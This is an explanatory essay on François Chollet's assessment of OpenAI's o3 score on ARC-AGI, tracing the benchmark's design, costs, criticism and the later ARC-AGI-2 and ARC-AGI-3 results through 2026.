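# Chollet's verdict on OpenAI's o3: a breakthrough on ARC-AGI, but not AGI

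## The December 2024 post and the benchmark behind it

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI systems. People can solve its puzzles without special knowledge, but they have been hard for AI. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first benchmark in 2019. On 20 December 2024, he reported that OpenAI's new model o3 had scored 75.7% on it, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

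Chollet's post, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), appeared on the website of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. In it he called the result a genuine breakthrough in AI's ability to adapt to new problems. He also denied that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

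OpenAI never released the model that Chollet tested. The o3 it released on 16 April 2025 was a different model, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the December version o3-preview.

### The puzzles

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle, or task, in the first version (now ARC-AGI-1) is a set of paired coloured grids, an input and an output, and one hidden rule turns every input into its output. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, in up to ten colours. The solver sees a few finished pairs, 3.3 on average according to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It then gets a new input and must build the output, working out the grid's size as well as its contents. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts at each answer, but by 2024 the limit was two.

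ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page shows a simple task. One of its example inputs is a seven-by-seven grid, black except for two light-blue shapes, each a two-by-two square with one corner missing. In the output, a dark-blue cell fills each missing corner and nothing else changes. Most people will quickly see that the rule is to complete the squares. A text-only model such as o3-preview receives rows of digits instead of a picture, as in geometor's *002 • History*, which prints the same task with 0 for black, 8 for light blue and 1 for dark blue.

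Memorising that rule should not help with the next task, which has a different one. In a puzzle that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, L-shaped objects turn blue, U-shaped ones pink and h-shaped ones red, whatever their size or orientation. A solver that had learned to fill in the corner of every L would get it wrong. Chollet made the tasks by hand so that there would be no single generating program for developers to reverse-engineer. He designed them to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, numbers, shapes and goals that people have from birth or acquire very early. He also kept some of the tasks secret.

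The benchmark has 1,000 tasks. ARC Prize publishes 400 easier ones for training and another 400 for evaluation (the public set). Scores on a private set of 100 tasks decide the competition. The organisers introduced the last 100, the semi-private set, in mid-2024 for commercial models. These models run on their owners' computers, so testing one means sending the tasks to the company, and the organisers did not want to share the private tasks.

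The benchmark was still vulnerable to shortcuts. Two weeks before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged that teams in the first competition, in 2020, had between them solved 49% of the private tasks. All those teams used some form of brute-force search, in which a program tries very many combinations of grid operations until one fits the examples. This method doesn't rely on memorised answers, but it requires hardly any intelligence, and the organisers concluded that a large share of the tasks gave little information about intelligence.

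### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet worked at Google when he devised the benchmark, and programmers knew him as the creator of Keras, a software library for deep learning. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, an entrepreneur at the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize as a competition with about a million dollars in prize money. It became a nonprofit foundation in early 2025.

The 2019 paper that introduced the puzzles is mostly an argument about what they ought to measure. AI researchers had long judged systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as chess. Chollet objected that a developer can "buy" skill, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice data, and that skill of this sort shows little about how the system would cope with anything else. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with a general ability to learn. A chess program need not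 have any such ability. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, his formula averages the following quantity over a range of tasks:

(skill × generalisation) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is the information it takes in while learning the task. Generalisation is how far the task departs from anything the system or its developers had prepared for. If two systems reach the same skill on the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice is more intelligent. *PotARCin* (2026), a paper that tests how robustly models grasp the rules of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, applies these terms to a single puzzle, treating the solved examples as the experience and the rule the solver infers from them as the new skill.

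The formula accounts for information but not computing power. Chollet listed efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible later additions. Taken strictly, the 2019 definition therefore penalises a system for having practised on similar puzzles, but not for using an enormous amount of computation to reach the right answer. Both points matter for o3, which had trained on ARC tasks and got its best score at great expense.

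*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole concept reduces to it. ARC Prize also uses learning efficiency to define AGI. Its *ARC-AGI Series* page describes AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and rejects the popular definition of a system that can automate most economically valuable work. A reader who holds the economic definition would need quite different evidence to decide whether o3 qualified.

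### The scores

ARC Prize tested o3-preview twice on each of two sets of tasks, once with 6 samples (separate attempts) per task and once with 1,024. Chollet's table labels the 6-sample runs "high efficiency" and the 1,024-sample runs "low efficiency". These labels are easy to misread, and "low-compute" and "high-compute" are plainer.

| Task set | Low-compute run (6 samples) | High-compute run (1,024 samples) |
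|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public (400 tasks) | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The semi-private scores matter more because those tasks were unpublished. For comparison, Chollet reported scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, both OpenAI models without o3's long step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 32% at its high setting, according to a list by Knoop reproduced in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024).

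The threshold for the grand prize was 85%. Mitchell's *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) connects that number with a 2021 study at New York University, in which online workers got about 84% of answers right on forty tasks. The tasks came from the easier training set, so 84% probably overstates how well people would do on the evaluation tasks. The high-compute run beat the threshold by 2.5 points, which is less than the error expected by chance with only 100 tasks. It could not have won the prize anyway, because the rules required open-source code that runs without internet access on the private set.

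Towards the end of the post, Chollet added that a large ensemble of competition entries that used little compute could now score 81% on the private set. An ensemble pools the answers of many separate programs. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best single entry that year scored 55.5%. The 81% shows that a combination of specialised programs could score above 80%, which is a good reason not to read such a score as a sign of general intelligence. The ensemble was not necessarily better than o3 in its low-compute run, because o3 was scored on the semi-private set, which may differ in difficulty. Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 as "saturating", meaning that scores were getting so close to the maximum that the benchmark would soon stop separating one system from another.

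### What Chollet wrote, in order

The post opens with the scores, which Chollet called "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", meaning a sudden jump. He said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way the GPT models never had, and that readers would have to change their intuitions about what AI could do. Knoop's list makes the jump look a little less sudden. Between GPT-4o's 5% and o3's 76%, it has 21% for a preview of o1, 32% for o1 and about 50% for o1 Pro, all from 2024. Scores first jumped between the GPT models and the reasoning models, and o3 then raised them much further.

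After the table of results, Chollet wrote that the scores were not just the product of brute-force computing and that o3 was "a system capable of adapting to tasks it has never encountered before". This is the boldest claim in the post, and he did not qualify it. He was more careful in adding that o3 was "arguably approaching human-level performance in the ARC-AGI domain". He then cautioned readers about cost, noting that a person would solve a task for roughly five dollars, and argued that bigger versions of GPT-4 could never have produced these results.

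Chollet then turned to AGI under the heading "So is it AGI?" He wrote that ARC-AGI is "not an acid test for AGI" but a research tool for directing attention to unsolved problems, a point he said he and his colleagues had repeated dozens of times that year. "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", he continued, and he did not think o3 was AGI yet. He based this on o3's failures on "some very easy tasks", which he took to indicate "fundamental differences with human intelligence". Even the high-compute run missed about 9% of the public set, or some 34 puzzles, which Chollet described as straightforward for humans.

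Chollet also forecast how o3 would do on ARC-AGI-2, a harder benchmark in the same format that ARC Prize was preparing for 2025. Citing "early data points", he wrote that it could "potentially" reduce o3's score to under 30% even at high compute, while a smart person with no training would still score over 95%. He concluded that it was still possible to make benchmarks that AI does poorly on without relying on expert knowledge. He then extended this point into a test for AGI, which he said will have arrived when creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes "simply impossible".

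In the rest of the post, Chollet offers a theory of how o3 works, which he labels as speculation, and asks readers to study the puzzles it failed. He praises o3 again in the conclusion but does not repeat that it is not AGI, so someone who read only the first and last paragraphs would learn only about the breakthrough.

ARC Prize has updated the December 2024 post with dated notes. A note from April 2025 says that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested, and notes from March and December 2025 revise the costs. In a same-day blog entry also titled *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the programmer Simon Willison put the cost of the low-compute run on the public set at $6,677; the page now gives $66,772. The opening paragraphs still match the copy that Willison (2024) posted that day, and the judgments on the breakthrough and the acid test still match the quotations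 in Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), published a day later.

### How the claims fit together

Chollet praises o3 by comparison with earlier models but denies that it is AGI by comparison with people. His test for AGI depends on what people who write tasks can still do, not on o3 or any particular benchmark. A reader can therefore accept some of these claims and reject others. A critic might attribute o3's score to practice and expense and still agree that it was not AGI. Another might accept both the praise and the denial but find the AGI test too lenient, since it leaves out everything that ordinary people find difficult.

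Failing the benchmark is also stronger evidence about AGI than passing it. ARC-AGI-1 is a finite set of puzzles in one format, so a system that solved them all could still fail at other tasks people find easy, and a pass could never be enough to show AGI. But if AGI means that no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI, then one kind of task that people find easy and o3 cannot do is enough to show that o3 is not AGI. The 34 or so public puzzles that o3 missed therefore matter more to Chollet's conclusion that o3 is not AGI than the 366 it solved.

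That argument holds only if o3 failed in ways that people do not. The online workers in the 2021 study also got about one answer in six wrong, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chollet wrote of "fundamental differences", asserting that o3's errors were of another sort, but in December 2024 he had little to back this up beyond three pictured examples and a request for analysis. The expected result on ARC-AGI-2 was stronger support, though still only a forecast.

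The AGI test is hard to apply because no single benchmark can confirm that tasks easy for humans but hard for AI have become impossible to create. People can only keep trying to create them and failing. In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) adopted a more practical version as its measure of AGI, based on the gap between what is easy for humans and what is hard for AI. The gap reaches zero when there are no tasks left "we can find" that challenge AI, so the verdict depends on how hard and how cleverly people search.

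In 2019 Chollet was less guarded about what a pass would mean. He suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), and that its scope would be close to that of human cognition. He called these claims "highly speculative" and warned that they might fail if ARC turned out to have unintelligent shortcuts, so the 2024 post does not contradict the 2019 paper, though he claims much less in it. However, ARC became "ARC-AGI" only with the 2024 competition, and Mitchell complained that the new name gives the impression that solving the puzzles amounts to AGI.

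## How the two judgments on o3 held up

### Chollet's earlier prediction

Six months before the o3 result, Chollet did not think anything like it was close. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, from June 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a score of 80% on ARC-AGI within a year would mean that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, were on track for AGI. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach that score in that time. If one did, he would want to know how. He would still call it memorisation if a developer had trained the model on millions or billions of similar puzzles until they overlapped with the test.

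Jack Cole's approach, the leading one based on LLMs at the time, had reached about 35%. Chollet pointed out that it depended on millions of generated ARC-style tasks and on briefly retraining the model for every test puzzle. Without the retraining, he said, it scored 1 or 2%. He also told Patel that he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to something truly new to it.

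The high-compute run passed 80% with half the year to spare, but the low-compute run did not. Whether that refutes Chollet depends on whether o3 counts as an LLM. In the December post he treated it as more than an LLM, writing that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", which he took to be the inability to recombine knowledge while working on a problem. He based this claim on a theory of how o3 works.

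### Search, or many answers from one model?

According to Chollet, an ordinary LLM has absorbed millions of small programs from human text. A prompt fetches and runs one of them, but the model can't combine several into a new program for an unfamiliar task. He suggested that o3 does this by searching. In his account, o3 writes out many possible chains of thought (step-by-step reasoning in words), a second model rates them, and the search extends the promising ones and backs out of the rest. He compared this with Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaZero uses to explore moves in a board game. He wrote that outsiders could "only speculate" about the specifics, but in his conclusion he stated the search as fact.

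OpenAI's accounts are simpler. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the o models as still "just" LLMs and attributed o3's advantage over o1 to more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for correct results. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that early versions of o3 developed complex strategies from this training that no human had specified. On some programming problems, o3 wrote a slow but simple solution and used it to check a faster one. The paper is about programming, not ARC puzzles, but it counts against Chollet's further suggestion that o3 relied on reasoning examples labelled by human experts.

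Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the talk of tree search "misguided". According to Mitchell, o3 submitted the most common answer among its samples. In the forum thread *o3*, one participant first reasoned that o3 had to be growing a tree of thoughts, since a single chain could not use thousands of dollars of computing. The participant later reported rumours that it took a simple majority vote over a thousand separate chains.

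The token counts that ARC Prize published fit the voting account well. On the semi-private set, o3-preview used 33.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) for 100 tasks at 6 samples each, or about 56,000 per sample. In the high-compute run it used 5.7 billion for 1,024 samples per task, again about 56,000 per sample. The extra compute therefore seems to have gone into more attempts of the same length, not a deeper search. Each attempt was still long enough for o3 to try an idea, drop it and try another, so some search in Chollet's looser sense may have happened inside the chain of thought.

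If o3 is one language model answering many times, Chollet was wrong in June about what LLMs could soon do. His praise in December still holds even if he was wrong about how o3 works, because he was praising its results on unpublished puzzles.

### Practice on ARC tasks

The objection to Chollet's praise that comes closest to his own caveat is that o3 had been trained on ARC tasks. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set, but gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much of the score came from it.

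*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it was unfair to compare o3's scores with those of other AI models without a caveat, because the other models had not trained on the tasks. The post also objects that people had to arrange o3's practice. If AGI requires countless skills that are each as hard to acquire as ARC puzzles, it argues, a system that needs humans to set up its training for each one falls short. One commenter replied that progress in machine learning usually comes from using different data and a slightly different algorithm to get a better score.

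ARC Prize publishes the training set so that developers can use it, and 300 puzzles is far fewer than the millions Chollet had worried about. OpenAI staff also said the tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data. Recalling answers would not have helped with the evaluation tasks, but o3 could have learned what the puzzles are generally like, much as people improve at IQ tests by taking them. Under Chollet's 2019 definition, that makes its score less impressive.

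The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 offers the closest test of how o3 performs without training on ARC. OpenAI says it did not train this model directly on ARC tasks, though the training data probably included some that were online. ARC Prize tested the model on the semi-private set, where it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. At high effort it answered 37 tasks, mostly the easier ones, so ARC Prize discarded its 82% score on them.

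The 23-point difference between 53% and 75.7% can't be attributed to practice alone. The released o3 also had less computing power for each answer, could take in images, and had been tuned for chat by OpenAI, and any of these might have changed the score. But 53% without direct training is still far above GPT-4o's 5% and well above o1's 32%. This is the best evidence that the jump Chollet reported was real and not produced by 300 practice puzzles.

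### What the computing power bought

The high-compute run used about 172 times as much computing as the low-compute run and scored 11.8 points more. As 172 is about 2.24 factors of ten (its base-10 logarithm), the gain per tenfold increase was

11.8 ÷ 2.24 ≈ 5.3 points.

On the public set, o3 scored 8.7 percentage points higher with about 86 times the tokens, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase. These slopes are each based on only two data points, so they support only tentative conclusions. The improvement looks better as a failure rate, which roughly halved on the semi-private set, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

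Voting would explain why the extra computing helped so little. Suppose o3 gets a task right in 30% of its samples and its wrong answers vary widely. With six samples the right answer can lose by bad luck, but with 1,024 it will almost certainly win. If o3 instead keeps giving the same wrong answers, more samples won't help. If this explanation is right, the extra computing mostly made o3 reliable on puzzles it could already solve some of the time.

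How much it all cost is harder to say, because OpenAI had set no price for the model and ARC Prize had to borrow prices from others. It changed the price twice:

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Low-compute run, per task | High-compute run, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,460 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

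*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) still gives the original figures, and dividing the costs by the tokens gives the first two prices. ARC Prize never changed the number of tokens, but in March it switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model, and the estimates rose tenfold. *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported this increase for the high-compute run. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro, and most of the increase disappeared.

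ARC Prize seems to have missed one row when it last revised its current table. The low-compute run on the public set used 111 million tokens, which should cost $8,880 at $80 per million, but the table lists $66,772. The costs in the other three rows are correct at that rate. The $66,772 figure is ten times the $6,677 that Willison recorded in December 2024 and matches the March price, so it is most likely left over from an earlier version. The corrected cost would be about $22 per task instead of $167.

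By the latest estimate, the low-compute run cost about five times the $5 per task that Chollet said a person would charge, and the high-compute run about 900 times. Pfister and Jud, of the Lab42 AI Research Institute in Davos, think this expense shows that o3 relied on "massive trialling". They argue that every ARC puzzle has the same structure, in which the solver combines operations from a small stock, such as recolouring or mirroring, and can check any combination against the solved examples before submitting an answer. Trialling will therefore succeed given enough computing. Most problems outside ARC don't allow such checks before acting. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, for example, spoils the drink. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3's score came from knowledge and computing resources, not intelligence.

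Their point about the benchmark is good, and brute-force programs had already proved part of it in 2020. Their diagnosis of o3 is weaker because it relies on Chollet's speculation about search to explain how the model works. They also have to explain the low-compute run, which reached 75.7% with six attempts per task. Mitchell also called the method brute force at first, but she changed the term to "heuristic search" because a trained model was choosing which lines of reasoning to write.

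When ARC Prize later launched the successor benchmark, it credited systems like o3-preview with going from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence and called them highly inefficient (ARC Prize, 2025). That is still a breakthrough relative to earlier models, but it is a smaller claim than the December post's about approaching human-level performance.

### The puzzles o3 missed

Chollet's case that o3 was not AGI began with the 34 public puzzles it missed at high compute. He gave no human success rates for those puzzles, and people don't find the whole public set easy, since their average score in ARC Prize's records is 64%. Careful solvers do much better. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and that every task was solved by at least one of them.

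Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher who blogs as anokas, looked at the failures within days. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, he sorted the tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on small tasks and badly above roughly 512 cells, while o3 began to struggle at perhaps 4,096. In a study that gave each task to about ten online workers, the puzzles varied in difficulty, but size had little to do with it. o3 beat the average worker on small grids but did worse on the largest.

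Bober-Irizar attributed this to the input format. The model receives the grid as one long line of digits, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. In several failed tasks, o3 clearly used the right approach but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

He also ran an experiment on the smaller model o1-mini, because he had no access to o3. He retested o1-mini on 57 tasks it had solved before, and it solved 39 of them again. He then doubled every row and column in those 39, which leaves the rule unchanged and makes the puzzle hardly any harder for a person. o1-mini solved 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of that drop is luck, since o1-mini is inconsistent even on unaltered puzzles, but the failure rate in the retest is too low to explain a drop from 39 to 8.

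Chollet had rejected this kind of explanation in his interview with Patel. He said that the grids are small and use only ten symbols, and that a model trained on particular tasks handles variations of them well, so models must struggle because the tasks are unfamiliar. Bober-Irizar's result is hard to reconcile with that, at least for o1-mini, which failed on rules it had just applied correctly. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) hypothesize a similar bottleneck. They add that when the input is an image, a model that cuts it into patches can also blur the boundaries between cells.

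If grid size explains much of o3's performance, it weakens both of Chollet's judgments. Most ARC tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that learns to handle grids of that size will suddenly solve most of the benchmark, and its reasoning will appear to have improved more than it has. A failure on a very large grid may also be weak evidence about reasoning. Bober-Irizar did not fully excuse the models, since one could reasonably expect an AGI to handle a bigger grid. Under Chollet's criterion, too, a puzzle that people find easy and o3 gets wrong counts against o3, whether the fault lies in perception or in reasoning. But the failures don't establish his stronger claim that they reveal "fundamental differences" in intelligence.

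### Right answers from the wrong rules

Puzzles that o3 got right provide better evidence of such differences. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to write down the rule they had found as well as the answer. The group tested the released o3 on 480 tasks from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC in which each puzzle tests one basic concept, such as inside and outside. With the grids given as text, o3 scored 77% at medium effort, compared with 73% for people.

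The team then judged the rules by hand. In a run where o3 could use programming tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on something the designers had not intended. For people the share was about 7%. Some of the models' unintended rules treated the numbers that stand for colours as though their size mattered. In one task the solver should delete the top and bottom objects, but o3's rule was to delete the smallest ones, and that rule did not fit all the examples. Human rules mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules tended to be about cells, rows and values.

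The comparison is imperfect because people saw pictures and o3 saw digits, and nobody has checked whether people given digits would use similar shortcuts. The team also could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. Still, the difference between 27% and 7% is large, and it supports Chollet's claim without depending on the 34 failures. Nearly three-quarters of o3's correct answers fall outside that 27%, and most of those came with the rule the designers had in mind.

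When the researchers showed o3 images instead of text, its score fell to 29% with programming tools and to about 6% without them. Yet with the tools it stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks, so it had understood more than its answers showed. This fits Bober-Irizar's view that perception holds the models back.

A follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), tested how firmly newer models, not including o3, grasp a rule. It used 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best model overall got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the tasks. If errors were spread at random, a model with 63% accuracy would get all ten right on only about 1% of tasks. So the models seem to grasp some rules fully and others only in part.

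### The forecast for ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's remaining argument was a prediction that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and a smart person over 95%. The new benchmark came out in March 2025 with the same coloured grids, but its designers had removed the evaluation tasks that brute-force programs solved in 2020 and made the rules harder to combine. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks in which several rules interact, each step depends on the one before, or the way a rule applies depends on the context. One puzzle asks the solver to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape.

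The released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and about 3% at medium. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise, so both scores are effectively zero. But they are an imperfect test of Chollet's forecast, because he made it about o3-preview, which had done much better than the released model on the first benchmark.

For o3-preview, there are only estimates. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it used tasks carried over from the first benchmark to estimate that the model would score about 4% at low compute and might reach 15 to 20% at high compute, costing thousands of dollars per task. Both figures are below 30%, but they rest on partial results and come from the organisation that made the forecast.

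The part of the forecast about humans is less well supported. ARC Prize tested 407 people, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task solved. Its figure of 100% for humans means that at least two people solved each task in the evaluation sets, which was a condition for including the task. It doesn't mean that any one person solved them all. The average test-taker scored 60% by ARC Prize's count at launch. The later paper reports 66% of attempted test grids, or 75% when the results are grouped by task. Chollet's forecast was about a smart human rather than an average one, and some participants may well have been capable of 95%, but none of these figures shows it.

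ARC Prize also designed new tasks around the weaknesses it had found in AI reasoning systems. A low score on tasks chosen this way is a poor measure of how far o3 was from human ability in general. But it does show that people could still write tasks that ordinary test-takers solved and o3 did not, which is enough to support Chollet's claim that o3 was not AGI. The new tasks also generally have larger grids, so the difficulty with larger grids that Bober-Irizar found in the first benchmark may account for some of the failures in the second.

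## Chollet's AGI test applied to the models that followed

To apply Chollet's AGI test, researchers can write tasks that ordinary people find easy, give them to the best AI available, and see whether it fails. ARC Prize has done this with two new benchmarks since the o3 result, and AI caught up with both much faster than with the original.

### ARC-AGI-2 from 2025 to 2026

The released o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task. The company Poetiq had reached 54% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per task, by adding a refinement loop. *ARC Prize 2025* explains that in such a loop, a system keeps revising its solution to a single task in response to feedback. By September 2026, models had little room left to improve on the test. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that model at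 95.0% and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic at between 89% and 93%.

Competition entrants took longer, because their programs have to run offline. The best entry in 2025 scored 24.03%. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026 that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. In the December 2024 post, ARC Prize had promised to keep the competition going until someone produced an efficient open-source solution scoring 85%, which took almost two years.

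Some of the rise probably reflects effort aimed at the benchmark. In a February 2026 post, quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex, Chollet wrote that the big labs had directly targeted ARC-AGI-2. Some of the tasks also needed little general ability. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each.

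How the systems came to solve these puzzles doesn't matter for Chollet's test. Puzzles of this kind are no longer hard for AI, so they no longer show that AGI is missing. Someone has to write tasks of a different kind to find out whether the ability extends further.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games, on 25 March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what a model receives at each step: a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells the model what the objects are, what the actions do or what counts as winning. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to move around to discover that the guards exist and what they do.

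A model scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline. To set that baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games before the launch, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Each action gives the player a little more experience with the game, so the score comes closer than the grid puzzles did to Chollet's 2019 idea of intelligence as efficient learning. However, the baseline leaves out people who never finished a level, so it can't show how many people found the level easy.

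Early scores were below 1%. R&D World reports that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September with two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

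### Why one model had two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. Memory matters a lot in these games because the player may need on the fiftieth move something it worked out on the tenth.

The official harness had handled memory badly when ARC Prize tested Sol. According to Noqta, it kept a record of Sol's moves but discarded the reasoning for them. Sol could see that it had moved a purple block, but not the hypothesis behind the move. Once the conversation passed about 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, which contained Sol's first discoveries.

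OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun in which Sol kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations (compaction) instead of losing them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text per game. With the new settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

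ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes the same comparison for Astra. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. In the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". The 99.9% is the best of six adapter runs, but the worst was only about three points lower. The adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098.

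OpenAI's launch page sets Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about the harness. The two figures come from different harnesses, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. Intenex quotes an OpenAI estimate that Sol would have scored roughly 30% in the adapter, which allows a fairer comparison:

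| Model | When reported (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol and about twice as high as Opus 5. The eightfold gain over Sol is very large for one summer, but well short of the nearly thirteenfold gain that the mismatched figures suggest. The harness also affects the gap between models in the December scores, which Faisal reports. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points in the standard harness but by only 2.5 in the adapter.

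Other developers went further than OpenAI. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With this harness, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99%. The team raised these scores by rerunning games that had gone badly and keeping the better results. Even so, the results suggest that models available in July, when Sol's official record was below 8%, could already handle most of these games.

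### The verdicts of September 2026

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. At maximum effort in the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize said that before the launch it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a model that solved a game would need much more exploration. Instead it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

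Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the exact order of its next moves. One entry is a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract a second to 2 and shorten the first to 1. Beam AI reports that Chollet regarded this modelling of unfamiliar games as new behaviour, but he declined to call Astra AGI because there were only benchmark scores so far.

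ARC Prize also declined to call the model AGI. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports.

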